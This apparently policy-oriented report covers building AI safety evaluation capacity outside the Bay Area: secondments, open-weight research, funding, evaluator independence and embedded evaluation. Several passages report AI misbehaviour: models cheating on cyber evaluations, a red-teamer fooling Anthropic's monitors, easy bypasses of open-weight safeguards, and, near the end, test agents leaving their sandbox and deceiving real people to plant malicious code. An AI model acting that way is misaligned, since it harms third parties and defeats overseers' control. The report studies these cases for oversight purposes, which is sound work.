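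All these studies concern academic research, mostly measured by publications. An evaluator's best work may be a test that is kept secret, so the percentages should not be applied directly to AI.

### The Bay Area and London

The two main clusters in AI safety are the San Francisco Bay Area and London. In the Bay Area, a researcher can leave a developer such as OpenAI for an evaluator such as METR without moving house or losing touch with former colleagues. London is the only place outside the United States with a leading Western developer (Google DeepMind), a large government testing team (UK AISI) and an established independent evaluator (Apollo Research).

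London's cluster is useful but depends heavily on one developer. UK AISI decided early on to open an office in San Francisco, which suggests it did not think London was close enough to the other developers.

If Waldinger's finding applies to evaluators, Berlin or Paris would not need to reproduce either cluster. An experienced tester in Berlin who regularly ran tests with colleagues in London could gain more than one who rented a desk in San Francisco but had no joint project. New graduates, however, would probably learn more by spending their first year or two in an established team than by joining a new institute where nobody had time to teach them.

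### Ways to build contact elsewhere

Secondments, in which an employee works for another organisation for a fixed period, look like the most promising way to transfer methods. If DE-AISI had forty specialists and sent four at a time to UK AISI for six months, eight could go in a year, using a tenth of the specialists' working time. Those seconded could learn how to build a simulated network, which results to distrust, and how much effort to spend on prompting before deciding that a model can't do something. They might not see everything, because UK AISI presumably has to keep some of what developers tell it confidential.

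British testers would also have to give up time to teach visitors. In Collins's laser study, the most advanced British laboratory seems to have become less accessible as enquiries increased. The same could happen at UK AISI if every new institute wanted to send people. Visitors who stayed long enough to do useful work would be less of a burden than a series of delegations.

Governments could also second testers to AI companies, where they would learn more about how developers work and what those companies are planning. But the testers would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and might find it awkward to criticise recent colleagues. An institute could reduce the second problem by not letting returning testers lead tests of their host company's models for a year or so.

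Visiting posts bring the expert to the new team. The Russian physicist could see that Glasgow was wasting time on its vacuum pump because he was standing next to it, and a visiting evaluator might find similar waste in another team's testing software. The visitor should be someone who still runs tests, because a well-known professor might attract more attention but know less about the details.

Fellowships suit beginners better than secondments do. They can give a graduate a supervisor and a first set of contacts, but the graduate's home country benefits only if there is a suitable job there afterwards. The lack of data on how many participants stay in the field makes it hard to compare fellowships with secondments.

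Workshops are cheaper than any of these, but meeting people is not enough. When Collins told the British laser laboratories about each other, they arranged no new contacts. A workshop would probably achieve more if the participants shared a task. For example, two institutes could each run the same evaluation on the same open-weight model, which would not require a developer's permission, and then meet to find out why their scores differed.

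Some tacit knowledge also becomes easier to share over time. Collins describes how scientists learn which details matter and package difficult procedures so that others can use them. UK AISI's Inspect software already packages the routine parts of an evaluation, so newcomers can spend their visits on the parts that still depend on judgement.

Evaluators who have learned a method can take it home and teach it to others. But news about a developer's next model goes out of date within months, and getting it depends on someone inside the company being willing and allowed to talk.

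### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers (Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang) for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

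Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

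OpenAI disputes this. According to ABC News, OpenAI said on 9 October that the dismissals followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company called the matter a breach of trust but gave no specifics.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information that company policy forbids them to share. A developer also has good reasons to control some information, such as customers' data or unfixed security flaws.

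Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest choice is to say less or ask a lawyer first. This worry is reasonable, but so far no one has measured such an effect.

A developer and an evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing which employees may talk to the evaluator and which subjects need approval. The developer would also promise not to punish anyone who kept to those terms. Some conversations would become more formal, and the evaluator might hear fewer rumours about the next model. But an engineer who noticed a strange test result would know whether they could safely mention it. An evaluator should also know several people at each company, since an institute whose only contact at OpenAI was Korbak would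 have had to start again in October.

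## What can be done without access to the leading models?

A lot of safety research can be done without special access to the leading models. Some of it needs only an open-weight model, and some needs no AI model at all. The table sorts the main kinds of work by the minimum access each needs.

| Work | Least access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | Proving when a human can trust the winner of an argument between two AIs |
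| Statistics of testing | Published results | Working out how many attempts a test needs |
| Verifying computing use | A small model | Checking that a developer trained a model the way it said |
| Interpretability | An open-weight model | Looking for internal activity that accompanies lying |
| Training experiments | An open-weight model, or a small one trained from scratch | Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data |
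| Safeguard research | An open-weight model | Measuring how easily fine-tuning removes refusals |
| Capability warnings | The newest closed models | Finding out whether a new model can break into a bank |
| Audit of one system | That system | Checking whether a product's filters work |

### Work that needs no frontier model

In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. A dishonest system can split its argument into so many steps that its honest opponent cannot find the false step in a reasonable time. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI designed a version in which one side breaks the question into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They proved in 2025 that the honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that small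 errors in the estimates do not change the final answer. It is unclear how many real questions meet that condition, and finding out would take experiments with models.

Anyone can calculate how many attempts a test needs, and doing so could improve tests that only a few institutes can run. Many published results rest on very few attempts. UK AISI, for example, usually gives a model ten attempts at a simulated network. If one model's true success rate were 30% and another's 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so going from ten attempts to 42 would raise the cost per model from $850 to about $3,600.

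Researchers can also develop ways to verify how much computing a developer used to train a model, which matters for laws that apply only above a certain amount. In one proposed check, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector reruns randomly chosen stretches to see whether each snapshot leads to the next. If 5% of the stretches were false, rerunning 60 would catch at least one about 95% of the time. A university could use a small model to look for ways to cheat this check, but applying the check to a frontier model would require the developer's cooperation.

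### What open-weight models are good for

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, UK AISI, Oxford and other institutions ran a training experiment that no outsider could have run on a closed model. They tested whether a developer could make an open-weight model safe in a way that users could not undo. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them.

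The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of it, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so filtering would not protect a model that can search the internet. The filtered models were hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight ones, and it is uncertain how well the method would work in models that large.

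Open-weight models are also useful for studying real threats. Software companies sometimes publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can read the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the American research group used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The group succeeded for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and a European institute could have done the same without asking anyone for access.

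Open-weight models also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, because no company can change or retire a model that a laboratory has downloaded. Even UK AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open-weight models for some of its work.

### How far behind are they?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading open-weight models could hack about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

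To measure the gap, the institute gave each model the same tests, looked for an earlier closed model with a similar score, and counted the months between the two releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The four-month figure comes from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026 and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

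The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network. Each model had ten attempts, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Other measurements give a similar picture, although they don't all move in the same direction.

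| Measured by | Skill | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | December 2026 | About 5 |

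The last row comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The institute concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

It is less certain that the gap has narrowed since 2025. The July estimate is based on two open-weight models, and its range overlaps with the earlier one. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is also at the top of the July range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores behind that figure come from only a few tests. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half a year".

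A lag in months can also make an open-weight model sound closer to the frontier than it is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier on a general index, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. The gap can be much larger on hard tasks. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint test by the British and American institutes in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Yet Kimi K3 captured The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed, only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

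### What half a year means for a finding

Suppose UK AISI discovered something worrying about how Mythos 5.1 hacks, and a laboratory in Berlin without access to the model wanted to investigate it independently. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027. By the time the laboratory could use it to check the finding, Anthropic would already have replaced Mythos 5.1.

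Evaluators can also estimate how much more a current closed model can do than an open-weight one. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months means closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the best open-weight model could complete a task that takes an expert five hours, the best closed models could complete one that takes 9 to 14 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend in April, so the difference may be larger.

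Open-weight models are much better for demonstrating a danger than for ruling one out. If GLM-5.3 can turn a Firefox fix into an attack, better closed models very probably can too. But if GLM-5.3 fails at a task, a government learns very little about what Mythos 5.2 can do.

Testing open-weight models is also a poor way to predict sudden jumps in capability. AISI says it cannot predict from its comparison whether open-weight models will repeat the recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A government that had tested only open-weight models in April would have missed the gains in both.

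All these lags are measured from the day a developer releases its closed model. If the developer had already used the model internally for two months, the lag of 4 to 7 months would be 6 to 9 months. The difference matters to a government worried about what happens inside AI companies.

### What does not transfer

Results about safeguards transfer especially badly from open-weight models to the leading models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but repeating the request a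 few times was enough to get it to comply.

One reason for the difference is that a closed product has protections outside the model. Its developer can screen requests, monitor accounts and ban users. A laboratory can study this kind of screening by building a similar filter around an open-weight model, but it can't learn from this whether OpenAI's filter works.

Interpretability results have a better chance of transferring, because most leading models share a basic design. But a probe that detects lying in Kimi might fail in Claude because the companies trained the models differently. Researchers can test a method on models from several developers before they rely on it. If it works on four unrelated families, it is more likely to work on a fifth, though someone with access to the closed model still has to check.

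Developers may also change an open-weight model before releasing it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's networks. The measured lag might have been shorter without this step, and someone with enough computing power might be able to restore that ability.

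### Relying on Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models in these comparisons all come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but the table accompanying Epoch AI's general estimate lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's interface. Companies can also attach conditions to the weights they publish, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. A laboratory can protect its existing work by keeping copies of the weights, but those copies won't help it study the next generation of models.

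Security is easier to manage in research than in everyday government use. A laboratory can run a downloaded model on computers without an internet connection, so the model can't send data to its developer. Ruling out a backdoor is much harder, and if researchers used the model to write their own software, hidden flaws could spread beyond the experiment. But looking for backdoors in these models is itself useful safety research, and European governments have a good reason to fund it.

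Researchers who want to avoid Chinese models have to accept older or weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scores 152. gpt-oss-120b is good enough for a lot of interpretability work, but not for warning a government about new AI abilities.

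Another option is to study Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with the means to reconstruct its training data. It is well behind the frontier, but researchers can trace a behaviour back to the text the model learned from, which they could not do with the weights alone.

### What an experiment costs

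Testing an open-weight model can be very cheap. AISI estimates that one run on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The six Firefox attacks cost about $6,000 in total.

Training is more expensive. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² computing operations, by a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. An Nvidia Hopper data-centre chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about 16,000 hours, which would cost roughly $48,000 at $3 per hour. A serious experiment might compare four models, bringing the computing cost to about $200,000. Two researchers for a year could easily cost another $300,000. The total, roughly half a million dollars, is similar to the average grant from the Alignment Project, UK AISI's research fund.

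The largest open-weight models need far more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, loading it would take at least 32 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining all its parameters would take around 500 of these chips, because training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, and would cost about $250,000 a week. Most laboratories would use cheaper methods that adjust only a small part of the model.

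### Public supercomputers

Europe has several public machines that could handle such experiments. The table compares three of them, using the 6.9-billion-parameter model as a yardstick.

| Machine | Chips | Chip-hours a year | Time to train the model on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 210 million | 40 minutes |
| Alps, Switzerland | Over 10,000 | About 90 million | 1.5 hours |
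| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 48 million | 3 hours |

No team gets a whole machine, but one with 1% of Isambard-AI could train the model in about 12 days. A lack of hardware is therefore unlikely to prevent a European university from doing this kind of research.

Getting time on a supercomputer may be harder. Researchers in EU countries can apply for time on JUPITER through national and European calls, and the EU also offers supercomputer time to start-ups and smaller companies that work on AI. Isambard-AI mainly serves researchers based in Britain, and Alps serves those in Switzerland and their partners. Safety researchers usually compete for time with climate scientists, drug designers and people building commercial models, and applying can take longer than running the experiment.

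A government could fix this at little cost by reserving some supercomputer time. One per cent of JUPITER would provide about 2.1 million chip-hours a year. For comparison, Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) says the Alignment Project had £5 million in computing credits from Amazon. At the same price of $3 per chip-hour, that would buy about 2.2 million chip-hours in total.

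### Who pays for alignment research?

The Alignment Project is the largest dedicated alignment fund covered here. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The average is £450,000 per project. Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, which suggests that a lack of money was limiting the field, although the institute doesn't say how many of the rejected projects were good.

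Many of the projects are theoretical. For example, one team of economists is studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what the systems should remember. That team includes professors from Yale and MIT, and another grant went to Stanford, so the fund also supports American research. Funding American researchers makes sense if Britain wants good results, but it does less to build capacity in Britain.

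AI companies provide part of the money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. A funder that large could influence which questions researchers consider worth asking, even if it has no say over individual grants. The fund's future is also uncertain, which makes it hard for a university to hire a permanent researcher. The announcement promised a new round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

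Canada has a smaller institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It helps fund the Alignment Project, which supports four Canadian researchers, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta. LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, started with about $30 million in donations.

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI that is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception. LawZero can do this work without access to anyone else's closed model.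 But if Scientist AI is to supervise more capable systems, LawZero will have to test it on them.

The table converts these sums at $1.30 to the pound and $0.70 to the Canadian dollar.

| Organisation | Funding | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | $86 million a year |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million a year |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, first round | $35 million |
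| LawZero | Initial donations | $30 million |

Continental Europe has capable university groups, but no alignment fund of comparable size appears in this record. For example, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen has a group working on AI safety, and ETH Zurich has one working on the security of AI models. Both can do most of the work listed in the upper part of the first table. A European version of the Alignment Project that included computing time with each grant would probably help them sooner than a new laboratory.

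### Does a country need its own frontier developer?

Supporters of a national AI champion have a reasonable safety argument. Some safety methods have to be part of a model's training, and only a developer can try them at full scale. A developer also trains engineers who know how large models go wrong, and a government can more easily get model access from a company on its own territory. Britain's experience lends some support to the point about engineers, since Irving and other senior staff came to UK AISI from Google DeepMind.

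Most of the work described here did not need a leading domestic AI developer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small models, and the Firefox experiment used a free model. LawZero is based in Canada, whose main AI developer, Cohere, is not at the frontier. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, the Astralis Foundation argues that countries other than the United States and China can contribute as independent evaluators and by verifying international agreements. It also mentions their talent and role in the chip supply chain.

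A domestic developer that trails the frontier helps local researchers less than it might seem. If European companies are still 6 to 12 months behind the leading models, as Negele and colleagues estimated, a researcher in Paris can already download a Chinese model at least as advanced as any a European company could offer. A French company could still provide training data, early versions of its models and conversations with its engineers, which a download does not include.

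Funding a developer would also be an expensive way to get safety research. In Grimm's example, three governments pay Mistral $3 billion a year, which would cover 85 rounds of the Alignment Project. There may be other good reasons, economic or military, to spend that money on a developer. A public model like Apertus could meet much of the need for training experiments.

The argument for having a domestic AI company is strongest for capability warnings and audits, which do require the newest models. But the company would help with these only if its models matched the leading ones.

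## When should anyone believe an evaluator's findings?

Most governments will have to decide whether to believe somebody else's test of a new model. A finance ministry in Lisbon might read that a model can break into a bank, for example, and have no way to repeat the test. It can still ask five questions about the evaluator:

- Did it know how to run the test well?
- Did it have enough access to answer the question?
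- Was it free to publish what it found?
- Did it, or anyone who funds it, have a financial or political stake in the result?
- Can somebody else check its methods?

An evaluator's competence is hard to judge from outside, because a badly run test can still produce a precise number. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that agents score higher with more computing power. Readers should therefore look for evidence that the evaluators examined how the model got its answers, and for a statement of how much computing power they allowed.

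Government institutes have begun to agree on what makes a method checkable. Their International Network finished its first guide for third-party evaluators in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards. Publishing those could help attackers and let future models learn the test answers in training. Outsiders can therefore usually check an evaluator's reasoning but not rerun the exact test.

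### What evaluators give up for access

An evaluator without legal powers needs the company's permission to see anything that isn't public, and the company can set conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

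Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

METR addresses this problem by disclosing the redactions. It had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It made a similar statement earlier in the year about its pilot with four developers. Disclosure prevents a company from hiding that it has censored a report, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

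The evaluator's independence can also be in doubt. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation organisations, for its members' links to the AI industry through donors and former jobs. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to its *Governance* page, the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025.

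A follow-up, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report.

These are good reasons to tighten the standard, but Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations clearly captured. Shared donors and former jobs give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. However, an evaluator could soften a report without leaving evidence.

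Of these problems, the fear of losing access is probably the hardest to fix. A waiting period can deal with job offers, but no rule can stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back. Government institutes like UK AISI have the same problem. They don't need private donors, but their ministers may be seeking investment from the company whose model the institute is testing.

### A sceptical reading of Zero Energy

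UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on its Zero Energy network makes an alarming claim and includes its weaknesses, so it is a good test case. The institute spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. Both are reasons to think the builders were competent.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the testers gave each model nothing except the objective of taking administrative control of the research systems.

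GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. A sceptic should ask why the twelfth didn't finish, because an evaluator could improve a result by leaving out failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. Counting that run as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra 11 successes in 12 runs.

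GPT-6.2 Astra's result is unlikely to be luck. A model with a true success rate of 75% would win twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all twelve runs used the same network, so they show how reliably the model can defeat Zero Energy but are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run got most of the attention, but its median run took about three times as long, at 15.4 hours, and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

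The setup error is a more serious weakness because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could have got in from outside. But the error didn't make the network easy for every model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and that model presumably faced the same error. Rerunning the test on a corrected network would show how much the error mattered.

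The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder or respond. A real team would have had about 15 hours to catch GPT-6.2 Astra in a typical run, but we can't tell from the test whether the team would have succeeded. The table shows how this and other conditions probably affected the result.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
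| Setup error | Overstates the models' ability to break in from outside |
| No security staff | Overstates the danger to a company that has them |
| One Windows protection off, and updates only from before September 2026 | Overstates the danger to a fully protected network |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way |
| No human helping the model | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with it |

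The result is good evidence that both models can reliably take over one well-secured but unmonitored network when their safeguards are off and they have a head start. It doesn't show how many real companies would be vulnerable.

The institute's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and helps pay for its Alignment Project. The institute's finding supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber capability. A company might dislike such a finding because it invites regulation, or welcome it as evidence of a powerful product, so we can infer little from the agreement about whether the institute was impartial.

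A second evaluator's results are more helpful. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the commercial evaluator Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both evaluators found a large improvement, but Irregular also found a limit, since neither model solved an "elite" challenge. Astra scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Irregular has worked with UK AISI on earlier research, so the two sources are not completely independent.

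### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Sometimes an evaluator checks a developer's argument without testing the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody had given them. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It is 186 pages long, according to a LessWrong guide, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

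For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But it thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If so, the finding will become less reassuring as the models improve.

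METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have been more reassured than METR was, which is a strong argument for giving outside reviewers access to private material.

METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer can find a weak step in such a report, but will probably not find a problem that the company missed or left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

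METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was part of the same assessment from which Anthropic removed so much evidence. Greater access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but the public could check less of that basis.

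### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, can look for problems that the company's own reports miss. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher could disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also watched the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

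In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators. Much depends on the terms, and three groups soon proposed some.

In a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and how well aligned its models are. They recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. A quarterly report alone could come too late, because a company can launch a new model and replace it within three months.

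Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results. If a company claimed that its monitors caught 95% of agents' attempts to disable them, for example, evaluators could stage 100 attempts and count how many the monitors caught. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

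AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) concentrates on independence. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they write. Each developer should host several evaluator organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.

Having several evaluators is probably the best protection against any one of them being too lenient, because another could contradict it. That may be hard to arrange, because few organisations are qualified. Apollo and the forum's members would be obvious candidates for the work, which is a reason to have somebody else set the final terms.

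The European Commission's AI Office may help with this. It will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the office asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models used only in-house. It also asks when and for how long a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if the redactions affect its conclusions. Another possible topic is whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies or observe a cooling-off period.

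### Who is qualified?

The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The scores could matter to developers because they are expected under European rules to use qualified independent evaluators. The office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October.

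The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are assessing, the skills to test for it, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

The two scores will sometimes differ sharply. A new institute in Madrid with no industry contacts might do well on independence and poorly on experience, while METR might do the reverse. The AI Office could show this by publishing the scores separately. Experience is also hard to verify when confidentiality agreements cover an evaluator's best work, and the January workshop will cover how to take such work into account.

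### When tested agents acted against real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the relevant machines within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute reviewed 122 runs involving seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the company's Mythos 5 model was involved in 43 runs in total, including nine of those ten. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had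 been narrowly avoided in several cases.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so the agents had not broken out of a closed system. Faulty instructions also led some agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. But other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It had no system designed to monitor tests in real time, and the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI was also investigating itself, so it said it would work with METR on an independent review.

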